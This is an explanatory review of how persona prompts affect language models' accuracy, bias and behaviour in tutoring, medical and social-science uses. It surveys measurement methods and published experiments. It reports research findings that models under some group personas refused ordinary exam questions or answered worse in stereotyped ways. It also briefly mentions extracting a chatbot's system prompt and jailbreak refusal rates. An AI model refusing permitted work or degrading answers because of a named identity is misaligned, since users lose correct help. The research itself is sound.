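# Risks of persona-assigned language models in education, social science and healthcare

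## What it means to give a language model a persona

A persona-assigned language model is an AI text generator instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a doctor, a maths teacher, a patient with depression or a 60-year-old voter. The instruction is often a single sentence. Companies use such instructions to build tutors and medical assistants, and researchers and trainers use them to simulate survey respondents, patients and pupils. The wording can affect the voice of the answers, whether they are right, how cautious they are and how they treat different people.

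A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. After "Can you come", a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes the likelier of the two. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of human writing well.

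To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers put a system prompt before the conversation. Users normally do not see this passage, which sets the role, tone and rules for everything that follows. A persona prompt is an instruction, in the system prompt or elsewhere in the text, to answer as a specified kind of person or professional.

In education, one example is the system prompt for study mode, a tutoring feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. It includes the line "Be an approachable-yet-dynamic teacher". Simon Willison (2025) got the chatbot to print the prompt and reproduced part of it in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the launch. In healthcare, a sample prompt in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, begins "You are an AI physician's assistant". In social science, a typical prompt is "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", the example used in *LLM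 Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A prompt can also assign a persona without the words "You are". Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories giving a respondent's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, then stopped where the respondent's own answer would begin and had the model fill in the rest.

### How the added words work

Telling a language model "You are an emergency physician" makes it more likely to produce whatever tends to follow such a description in its training text: clinical vocabulary, a certain order of questions, perhaps a certain confidence. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts in that text as a stock of characters the model can draw on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection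 Model*, similarly argue that early training produces the ability to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum thread well requires some model of the person writing it. In their account, later training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits the way a one-line prompt can bring out a different character.

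The line adds no knowledge. It leaves the model's internal numbers as they were, and a short role description has no medicine or physics in it. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, with no access to the web. Playing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, it may well name France, the 2018 winners, as world champions. Calling it a football expert would not supply the missing result. A role can only make what the model already has more or less likely to appear. (A long persona prompt may also include real information, such as a patient's case history, but then the history is doing that work and not the role.)

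A model playing a persona can also show less ability than it has. Shanahan and colleagues reason that the underlying system is at least as capable as all the characters it can produce combined. A model playing a struggling pupil still has the knowledge of physics it would use when playing a professor.

Anthis and colleagues warn that naming a demographic group may move a model's output towards what people in that group write, but also towards what other people write about the group, such as blog posts on race or gender. They suspect that training on users' ratings also moves the output towards what a person who mentioned the group would presumably like to read.

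When a persona prompt leaves out a detail, the model fills it in during the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not commit to one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. By the same reasoning, a simulated patient whose prompt does not mention smoking could be a smoker in one session and a non-smoker in the next.

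Measuring the effect of a persona requires a no-persona baseline, which is the same model, task and settings with the persona sentence removed. The persona effect is the difference in some measured outcome between the model with the persona and this baseline. For study mode, the baseline would omit the line about the teacher but keep the instructions to give hints and check understanding. A comparison with the whole system prompt removed would measure the effect of the product's entire design. If Marks and colleagues are right, the baseline also has a character, the Assistant, so the comparison is between two characters.

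### Where persona words act inside a model

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traces the influence of a single persona word through three small models: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. These models are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position.

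The test used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The system prompt told the model that it was a certain kind of student, and only one word varied. The sixteen options were four racial or national labels, four colours, four compliments such as "good" and four insults such as "bad". The comparison prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

On average, the word mattered little. In the smallest model, the insulting words lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points relative to the complimentary ones. Racial and colour words showed no consistent pattern. But many individual answers changed, in both directions. The "good student" got 272 questions right that the "bad student" got wrong, and the reverse happened on 245 questions.

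Activation patching can identify which parts of a model produce a persona's effect on its answers. Poonia and Jain took the questions that one persona answered correctly and another answered wrongly. They ran the model under both personas and recorded its internal activity. Then they repeated the failing run, but replaced one component's output with its recorded value from the successful run. For each component, they measured how much the correct option's score rose, minus the average rise across all four options. If replacing a component's output restores the correct answer, that component carries some of the persona's influence.

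The first three MLP layers and a group of middle attention layers (layers 9 to 11 in the smallest model) stood out in the Llama models. In the first MLP layer, replacing the activity at the persona word alone had nearly as much effect as replacing it at every position. The early layers influenced the output almost entirely through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use in choosing an answer. In the smallest model, they also found individual attention units that gave extra weight to racial words.

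They also interpret the recovery of correct answers after patching in activity from the neutral prompt as a sign that racial labels introduce bias into the model's reasoning. The choice of questions weakens that interpretation. For the pair "helpful assistant" and "Asian student", they patched only the 262 questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt and incorrectly with the label, so some recovery was likely whatever the cause. The model answered another 227 questions correctly with the label and incorrectly with the neutral prompt.

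The experiment used one-word personas and models that are very small by 2026 standards, and Qwen showed strong effects in places where the Llama models did not. Still, the results make it hard to think of a persona as a style that these models apply after working out an answer. It is still unclear whether a large model would process a paragraph-long clinical role in the same way. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which breaks model activity into separate features, describes personas gradually diverging from the default Assistant across the layers.

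### Helping a user, imitating a person, and knowing about the user

A service persona is a role, such as doctor, tutor or grader, in which the model helps a real user. The standard for this kind of persona is whether the user gets correct, safe and useful help. A simulation persona is a role in which the model imitates a person, such as a patient, pupil or survey respondent. The standard is then fidelity, or how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the real people, including their mistakes and prejudices.

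Published surveys tend to classify personas differently. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) separate role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) divides earlier work into personalization and simulation. Both divisions are useful, but Tseng and colleagues' role-playing category includes both a model playing a doctor in order to diagnose and a model playing a character in a simulated society. A wrong diagnosis is a failure, but researchers may run a simulation precisely to study a character's wrong beliefs.

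Prompts often also include facts about the user, which are separate from the persona. Study mode's instructions, for example, tell the model to ask for the learner's goals or grade level and, if the learner doesn't answer, to aim explanations at a 10th-grade student. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) adds that lessons draw on memory from previous chats. A persona and a fact about the user can have very similar wording. Given "You are ten years old", the model should answer as a child would, while given "The user is ten years old", it should give a good answer that a child can follow.

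### A wrong answer to a physics question

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests personas that include "a person with primary school level education" on subjects that include physics. Suppose someone asks a model whether a hammer and a feather, dropped together on the Moon, land at the same time. Without a persona, it answers yes, because there is no air to slow the feather. With the primary-school persona, it answers that the hammer lands first because it is heavier.

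Playing a persona with little schooling is a fault in a tutor, even when the model does it well, because a child who trusts the tutor comes away with a false belief about gravity. The developer probably wanted short words and simple examples, but gave the limited schooling to the model instead of the user. The developer can fix this by telling the model how much schooling the user has, without limiting the model's own competence.

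The same prompt could be used in an exercise for trainee teachers, with the model as the pupil. The trainee needs a misconception to find and correct, so a correct explanation of air resistance would spoil the exercise. This failure, in which a simulated learner shows knowledge that the real learner would lack, is called competence leakage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore list it as a desirable property that a model's performance should match persona attributes such as education level. However, a wrong answer does not necessarily represent the learner faithfully. Some children with only primary schooling know about the hammer and the feather, and those who do not will be wrong for recognisable reasons. A model that picked its errors at random could get the right score without answering as any real child would.

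Sometimes one product needs both standards. Study mode's prompt suggests activities such as role-play and asking the user to teach the model. A mistake from the model can be part of the exercise while the pupil is teaching, but the same mistake is a fault if the pupil then stops and asks which object really lands first. So whether a persona's lower accuracy is a problem depends on how the model is being used.

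The two uses can also require developers to train a model in conflicting ways. Anthis and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness encourages positive and subservient behaviour that is untypical of people, and that a "harmless" model may imitate people less accurately because it suppresses their real biases.

### Why people use personas, and who can be harmed

Personas are appealing partly because they take a minute to write and don't require retraining the model. Developers have also hoped that they would improve the model's answers. In an older guide, Anthropic promised "enhanced accuracy" and said that the right role could turn its model into a "virtual domain expert". In its current guide, the company makes the smaller claim that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone.

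Schools and students want explanations at any hour, feedback on essays, and tutors that do not just hand over the answer. OpenAI gave that last concern as its reason for building study mode. It relied on instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". Those mistakes affect students, who have trouble noticing a wrong explanation of a subject they are still learning. Students may never see the prompt that gives a model the role of grading their essays. When teachers practise on simulated students, any harm comes later, to the real children they teach.

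Social scientists turn to simulated participants because recruiting people is expensive, representative samples are hard to get and many people do not respond. One modest use is to try out a study before people take part in it. The tool in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does this by generating 50 participants, each with a biography, within a demographic range that the researcher sets. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulations may neglect marginalized groups or stereotype them. Simulated members of a group may also differ less from one another than real members do (flattening). If a policy is based on such data, the people most exposed to its errors have had no chance to object to the answers given in their name.

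According to The Decoder, the World Health Organization's guideline on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, lists five areas of use in healthcare. A service persona fits several of them, such as answering patients' written questions or helping people look into their own symptoms. Simulation personas fit under medical and nursing education, where trainees can practise on simulated patients. Down To Earth's *Rapid adoption of AI-driven models underscores need to weigh out their benefits* reports that the organisation also warns of false or biased statements that could misguide health decisions, and of automation bias, the tendency of professionals and patients to overlook a machine's errors. Bad advice from a model in a doctor's role can hurt a patient the same day. Harm from unrealistic simulated patients is harder to trace, because students may carry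 the wrong habits onto a ward, where neither they nor their patients will have reason to connect a missed diagnosis with a prompt.

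## How a persona's effect on accuracy is measured, and what expert roles change

Most experiments on how personas affect accuracy have tested whether a model gets more answers right when the prompt gives it an expert role, such as mathematician or cardiologist. Published results include gains of more than 40 percentage points and losses of more than 50. Part of that spread comes from how researchers set up the comparison and which results they chose to report.

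### Changing only the persona

A fair comparison with the no-persona baseline requires keeping every other setting the same, including how randomly the model chooses tokens, how long it may reason, what answer format the prompt specifies and how the software finds the answer in the model's text. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that several lacked a no-persona baseline and one used a stronger model to process the persona's responses.

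The choice of baseline also matters, because many models come with a default system prompt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) kept the default prompt in its baseline and also tested an empty one. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, emptying the prompt lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 71.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.4% to 64.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model's 4.4-point drop is larger than many reported persona effects.

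Any change of wording alters some answers, so a difference between one persona prompt and one baseline prompt may have little to do with the role. In an extreme case, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, translated the same expert instruction into several languages and left the exam questions in English. Llama 3 8B scored 61.8% on MMLU with the English instruction and 33.3% with the Khmer one. To separate role from wording, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, wrote 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and compared the variation among them with the variation among 162 personas. Results varied more among the personas in all seven models and on all five datasets, so personas have some effect beyond that of rewording.

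Other controls show whether the expertise in a role affects accuracy. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested "profiles", instruction files of around 2,500 words that describe how a bioinformatician or a neurologist works. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each question under five system prompts: the matching profile, its opening sentence alone, a generic guide to scientific rigour, the profile of an unrelated profession, and "You are a helpful assistant". If the unrelated profile does as well as the matching one, expertise in the subject cannot explain a gain.

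Kassis's experiment also shows why researchers should repeat runs and retry failed calls. On 280 questions that the model answered three times, the profile's advantage over the baseline came out at 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 27.9% of the baseline calls failed at the first attempt for technical reasons, against 1.2% of the calls with the profile. If Kassis had counted those failures as wrong answers, the profile would have led by 17.6 points. After retries it led by 0.8. (Generic and mismatched prompts of similar length failed just as rarely as the profile, for unknown reasons.)

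### McNemar's test

Because both conditions use the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a teacher persona. It gets 700 right both times, 200 wrong both times, 40 right only with the persona, and 60 right only without it. Accuracy is 74% with the persona and 76% without, a difference of 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test leaves out the 900 questions on which the persona made no difference. It calculates how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, in either direction. This happens 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant. If only 40 questions had changed and they had split 30 to 10, the difference would still be 2 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.2% of the time. A test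 that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give about 30% in both cases, and so would miss a real effect in the second.

The same test suggests that luck could easily explain the "good student's" lead over the "bad student" among Poonia and Jain's one-word personas. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as their 272 to 245 about a quarter of the time.

To compare more than two conditions, such as seven doctor personas, researchers can use Cochran's Q test. If they then compare the conditions in pairs, they need a stricter threshold for significance, because some pairs will differ by chance. A non-significant result does not prove that a persona is harmless, especially when the test set is small.

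### Three measures of what a persona should do

Luz de Araujo and colleagues built a measure for each thing a persona ought to do. Let M(p,T) be the share of questions in task T that a model answers correctly with persona p, and let M(∅,T) be the share with no persona.

Expertise advantage is M(p,T) − M(∅,T), the model's score on task T with persona p, an expert in the task's subject, minus its score without a persona. If a model gets 140 of 200 physics questions right without a persona and 146 right as "an expert in physics", the advantage is 73% − 70% = 3 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ask only that the advantage not be negative. They argue that a model would ideally show its full competence without a prompt calling it an expert.

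Robustness is the worst such difference over a set of personas irrelevant to the task, and its ideal value is zero. Suppose the same model scores 71%, 69.5% and 68% when prompts give it three different names in turn. The differences from 70% are +1, −0.5 and −2 points, so robustness is −2 points.

Fidelity measures how closely the ranking of personas by accuracy matches the expected order. It uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of persona pairs in the expected order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if personas with primary, high-school, college and graduate education score 62%, 66%, 71% and 69%, five of the six pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement.

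Tau doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 69.7%, 69.8%, 70.0% and 69.9% would also give 0.67, although the differences are too small to matter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore resampled the model's responses 10,000 times and counted a correlation only if its 95% interval excluded zero. High fidelity to education level is appropriate when a model simulates a pupil, but not when it acts as a tutor.

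### The worst of twelve names

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured robustness with twelve names, such as Gustavo and Yumi, and separately with six favourite colours. Taking the worst result from a group biases the measure towards failure. If no name had any real effect and scores varied only because new wording flipped a few answers, each of the thirteen scores (twelve names and one baseline) would be equally likely to be the lowest. The baseline would be lowest one time in thirteen, so robustness would be negative about 92% of the time. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, the worst name would on average score about 1.6 points below the baseline, and a longer list of names would widen this gap.

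A significance test helps, but it should correct for picking the worst of twelve names. If each of twelve independent tests has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a loss, the chance that at least one will do so is 26%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a binomial test with a 5% threshold and do not describe such a correction. Another solution could be to compare the worst name with the worst of twelve paraphrases of a neutral prompt.

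Their main conclusion does not depend on this, however. They also fitted a regression, which estimates the average effect of each type of persona and does not pick out the worst. Names and colours still lowered accuracy significantly. And the largest losses, at almost 30 points, are much too big to come from choosing the worst of twelve nearly equal scores. (The names also signal gender and culture, so stereotypes may play a part.)

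### Results across nine models and 27 tasks

The experiment covered 21,575 questions in general knowledge, professional subjects, logic and mathematics. The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some expert roles were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". A model generated the other roles from each question, giving three experts of increasing specialisation, for example in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

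Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best, because roles written for each question never significantly lowered its accuracy on a task, and the middle level of specialisation raised it on 37% of tasks. The narrowest experts lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Expert roles tended to lower accuracy or have no effect in some subjects, including physics and engineering.

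Irrelevant persona details, such as names and favourite colours, affected accuracy more than they should. The share of tasks significantly affected ranged from 14%, for colours with Qwen2.5-3B, to 59%, for colours with Llama 3.1 70B and names with Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In a few tasks, every irrelevant persona beat the baseline, which suggests that almost any extra sentence can sometimes help. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used pattern matching to find the answers in the models' text, so some of the measured changes may reflect how a model formatted its answer rather than whether the answer was correct.

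Fidelity varied by model. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education on 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. On average, each step up in education added 0.7 points, each step closer to the subject added 0.2, and each step in specialisation added 0.8. The developer of an AI tutor would gain little from choosing carefully between "expert in algebra" and "expert in mathematics".

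Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first told the model to use relevant expertise and ignore irrelevant attributes. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in the role. The third combined the two. All three made results worse overall, but in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters they improved robustness and kept the benefit of expert roles. The two methods that began with a neutral answer also weakened fidelity, probably because the first answer anchored the revision. Weaker fidelity matters little for a service persona, but it could make a simulated pupil less realistic.

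### Whether expert roles raise accuracy

The best-known early test is *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), which tried 162 occupational and relationship roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with four families of open models. No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one, and some reduced it. Prompts that described the model's audience did slightly better than prompts that gave the model a role.

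Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise a good deal if one could choose the best role for each question. But when 162 roles are tried on a question, at least one will often give the right answer by luck. Their methods for predicting the best role often did no better than choosing at random.

The most favourable recent result has the same problem. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points from roles such as mathematician. For each model and benchmark, they give only the result for the best role in its best position in the prompt.

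For most of the open models, Khan and colleagues tried two roles in three positions and compared the best of these six prompts with the better of two prompts without roles. Role prompts therefore had more chances to win. If all eight prompts were equally good, a role prompt would score highest six times out of eight. When the models invented their own roles, only one role was tried in the three positions, so the figure would be three times out of five. Khan and colleagues report that role prompts won in about two-thirds of cases, roughly what chance would produce.

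The 44-point gain is also suspicious. Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 23.2% to 67.3% on a set of algebra questions with five options, where guessing gives 20%. The smaller and older Gemma 2 9B scored over 50% on the same questions without a role. Khan and colleagues' software took the first text that fitted the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. It may have misread many of Gemma 3's answers, and the role prompt could then have raised the score by changing how they began. On an elementary science benchmark, the same model fell from 85.4% to 51.4% with a role. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no McNemar tests and that small gains may not be real. They found that "amateur" usually led to lower scores than "expert", so the wording of a role can matter even if adding one does not help.

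Kassis used much stronger controls and found almost no effect. Across 4,488 questions in nine sets, the matching profile lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Accuracy was 0.5 points lower with the full profile than with its opening sentence alone, so the one-sentence role was within about 0.1 points of the baseline. Accuracy was slightly higher with the profile of an unrelated profession than with the matching one.

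On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, the matching profile lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The confidence interval for this drop excluded zero only when Kassis resampled whole groups of questions by body system. Gemini scored above 90% with every prompt on ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, so there was little room for prompts to change the score. With the full profiles, each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as with the baseline.

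The profiles did more harm when the model had to analyse data with software tools. It solved 46.7% of 60 bioinformatics problems with the profile and 56.7% without it. The software sent the long profile again at every step, which used up the model's token allowance. Attempts hit a time or token limit 88 times out of 180 with the profile, compared with 61 without it. Among first-run attempts that finished, the success rates were almost equal. Kassis works for the company that makes the profiles, so had no obvious reason to want this result.

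*Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven doctor roles on three sets of medical exam questions, using GPT-4o, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and four sizes of Qwen2.5. On two of the sets, accuracy with a role differed by less than 2 points from accuracy with a plain instruction or an irrelevant sentence, and on the third there was almost no difference. Most of the Cochran's Q and McNemar tests showed no significant difference.

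Making the role more senior did not help either. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.4% and 89.8%. It is reassuring for a service persona that the student role lowers accuracy so little, but a simulated student would still have nearly all of the model's knowledge. Exam accuracy also doesn't show the direction of errors, such as whether a doctor role rates cases as too urgent or not urgent enough.

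Liang and colleagues then identified the units in the Qwen models whose activity changed most under a given doctor role, and switched them off. If the model had separate reasoning pathways for students and residents, switching off the student's units should hurt the student role most, but it hurt the other roles about as much. The researchers conclude that roles change the model's style but not its reasoning. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because similar doctor prompts could all alter the model's reasoning in the same way. In much smaller models, Poonia and Jain traced the influence of persona words into the layers that help choose an answer.

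### Do roles help form and hurt recall?

Hu and colleagues argue that the results conflict because an expert role strengthens what a model learned in later training and interferes with its recall of facts. A model learns most of its facts in early training, and learns formatting, tone and when to refuse in later training on instructions.

In the study's main comparison, MMLU accuracy was 71.6% without an expert role, 68.0% with a very short one, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The researchers also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks in eight categories, with another model scoring the answers from 1 to 10. Long roles raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. A "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's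 safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

In one of their examples, Mistral 7B without a persona correctly worked out the probability that two dice total at least 3. Only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. With the mathematician persona, the model miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

PRISM, a proposed remedy, trains a model to use persona-style answers selectively. The model writes answers with and without a persona and judges which are better. It then trains a small add-on to reproduce the persona answers it judged better, and a switch that controls when the add-on is used. With Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left MMLU accuracy at 71.7%. The switch used the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, so PRISM preserved accuracy mostly by leaving the model unchanged.

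If expert roles generally hurt recall, they should also lower MMLU scores in other experiments. Zhuang and colleagues tested subject-expert roles on MMLU. The table shows their results for English role prompts alongside those of Hu and colleagues.

| Study | Model | No role | Expert role | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | −2.7 |
| | Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | −1.4 |
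| | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | −22.1 |
| | R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | −2.6 |
| | R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | −18.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | −0.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% | +0.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% | +1.5 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 61.8% | +0.7 |
| | Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 58.9% | +0.1 |

Hu and colleagues found a loss of accuracy in every model, while Zhuang and colleagues found almost none, even in Llama and Mistral models of the same size. The prompts are a more likely cause of this disagreement than recall. For social sciences and the mixed category that MMLU calls "other", Hu and colleagues used the role of "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" instead of an expert. With that role, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 68.0% on the mixed category, but from 77.3% to 21.8% on social sciences.

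A model that had merely lost access to its knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for random guessing, so something else probably went wrong. Hu and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than letting it write one. The role prompt may have shifted those probabilities for reasons unrelated to social science.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest instead that a role works when the model understands the role and its subject well. This fits the way gains grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no such benefit of size for their fixed expert roles. Zhuang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B fuller role descriptions in seven subjects. In anatomy, the drop in accuracy shrank from 9 points to 4. But they had chosen those subjects because a simple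 role had done badly in them, so some improvement was likely with any new wording.

Kassis and Liang and colleagues found small changes. Taken with the other results, this suggests that expert roles reduce recall in some small models with some prompts, rather than reducing accuracy in general. Most of the models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the main exception.

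The evidence that roles improve form is more consistent, but it relies on models as judges. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares prompts that end by calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task. The world-class version won 61.2% of comparisons overall and 74.4% for essays, but only 54.4% for translation, which could be due to chance. Because the comparison is between two roles, it does not show that either is better than no role.

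Model judges may also give longer answers higher scores. When Hu and colleagues had Mistral 7B score its own answers one at a time, it scored the answer written in the role of a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench, where a different model was the judge, the same role lowered Mistral's maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. They concluded that Mistral was giving high scores to long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. For PRISM's training, they instead showed the judge both answers together, in both orders, but their MT-Bench scores still came from a judge that marked each answer separately.

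In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 score different qualities of each answer separately, from 1 to 5. In the best role condition, software chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles for each question. Compared with no role, the average score rose from 3.64 to 3.92 for depth of expertise and from 4.69 to 4.81 for safety. It fell from 4.90 to 4.55 for clarity and slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01, for accuracy. The overall average barely changed.

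In medicine, the overall score rose from 4.394 to 4.457 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically strong gain. Roles did better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, than on requests for an explanation, where the plain model scored highest. Xiao and colleagues think caution and structure help people seeking advice, while plain language helps people trying to understand something. Answers with the chosen roles were also much longer, so the judge may have been rewarding length here too. No patients or doctors rated the answers.

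## Stereotyped errors when the persona names a social group

A persona can name a social group instead of a profession, as in "You are a physically disabled person". A model shows persona-induced bias when its performance differs between two personas for no reason related to the task. For example, if a model solves 70% of a set of algebra problems as an able-bodied person and 50% as a physically disabled person, the 20-point gap is persona-induced bias, because a physical disability does not affect the ability to do algebra.

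Stereotyped errors can occur without openly stated prejudice: a model can answer "no" when asked whether disabled people are worse at maths and still get more maths questions wrong when given a disabled persona. These errors also differ from faithful imitation of a group's opinions. A simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat should disagree about gun control, because real ones do, but they have no reason to disagree about the oxidation states of metals. Real groups sometimes have different average test scores, often because of schooling, but a prompt that names only the group doesn't specify the persona's education. Stereotyped errors are therefore usually a fault in simulation personas as well as service personas.

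### The first large experiment

Most later work builds on *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which assigned ChatGPT-3.5 to 19 personas covering disability, religion, race, gender and politics. The model answered about 4,200 questions from 24 datasets: 22 MMLU subjects, a test of reasoning about sport, and a set of short programming problems. The researchers averaged each score over nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction. Their main baseline was the persona "a human", which did not differ significantly from no persona.

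Across the 24 datasets, the physically disabled persona scored on average 33% lower than the able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 60% to 40% correct would count as 33%. Compared with the "a human" persona, the "religious person" scored 69% lower on college chemistry but only 11% lower on world history. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

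About 80% of the personas did significantly worse than "a human" on at least one dataset. With 24 datasets per persona, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the physically disabled, religious and atheist personas did significantly worse on at least 20 datasets each.

Many of the errors were abstentions, where the model declined to answer and gave the persona as its reason. Given the persona of a Trump supporter, for example, it wrote that it could not answer a question about transition metals because it cared about the president's policies rather than scientific knowledge. Abstentions made up 58% of errors for the physically disabled persona and 49% for the religious persona, but less than 11% of errors for personas based on race, gender or politics.

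The other errors were ordinary wrong answers, which are harder for a user to notice than refusals. To see whether the persona also affected these, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered under both. The gaps shrank where abstentions had been common, but they did not disappear. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona. That dataset has only 99 questions, and this analysis used a single wording and run, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

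The researchers then tried to remove the bias by adding instructions to the prompt, using two pairs of personas and four datasets for each. Telling the model not to refuse, or not to make stereotypical assumptions, had little or no effect. Telling it to assume the persona was as competent as any human widened the gap between the atheist and the religious person. Adding expertise to the persona did help, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. But a developer would have to know the subject of each question in advance, and a general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

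The wording of the personas probably produced more bias than a passing mention of a disability would. One version included the instruction that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two also required the model to stay true to the role. On the programming problems, the gap between the Obama and Trump supporters was 49% on average but 72% with one of the wordings. Still, an instruction to mirror a disabled person's knowledge does not justify wrong answers in chemistry.

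Gupta and colleagues also tested 12 personas on three other models, but with only one wording and one run. With Llama 2 70B, ten personas did significantly worse than "a human". With a later version of ChatGPT-3.5, all 12 did, and the drops were larger than with the original version. With GPT-4-Turbo, five of the 12 personas (42%) differed significantly, but the differences were small. The 42% refers to overall accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the 80% of personas that did worse on at least one dataset.

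### Do newer models still do this?

All four models are long out of date. Later experiments used different personas, prompts or tasks, so they are not exact replications, but they suggest that the large drops on exam questions have mostly disappeared.

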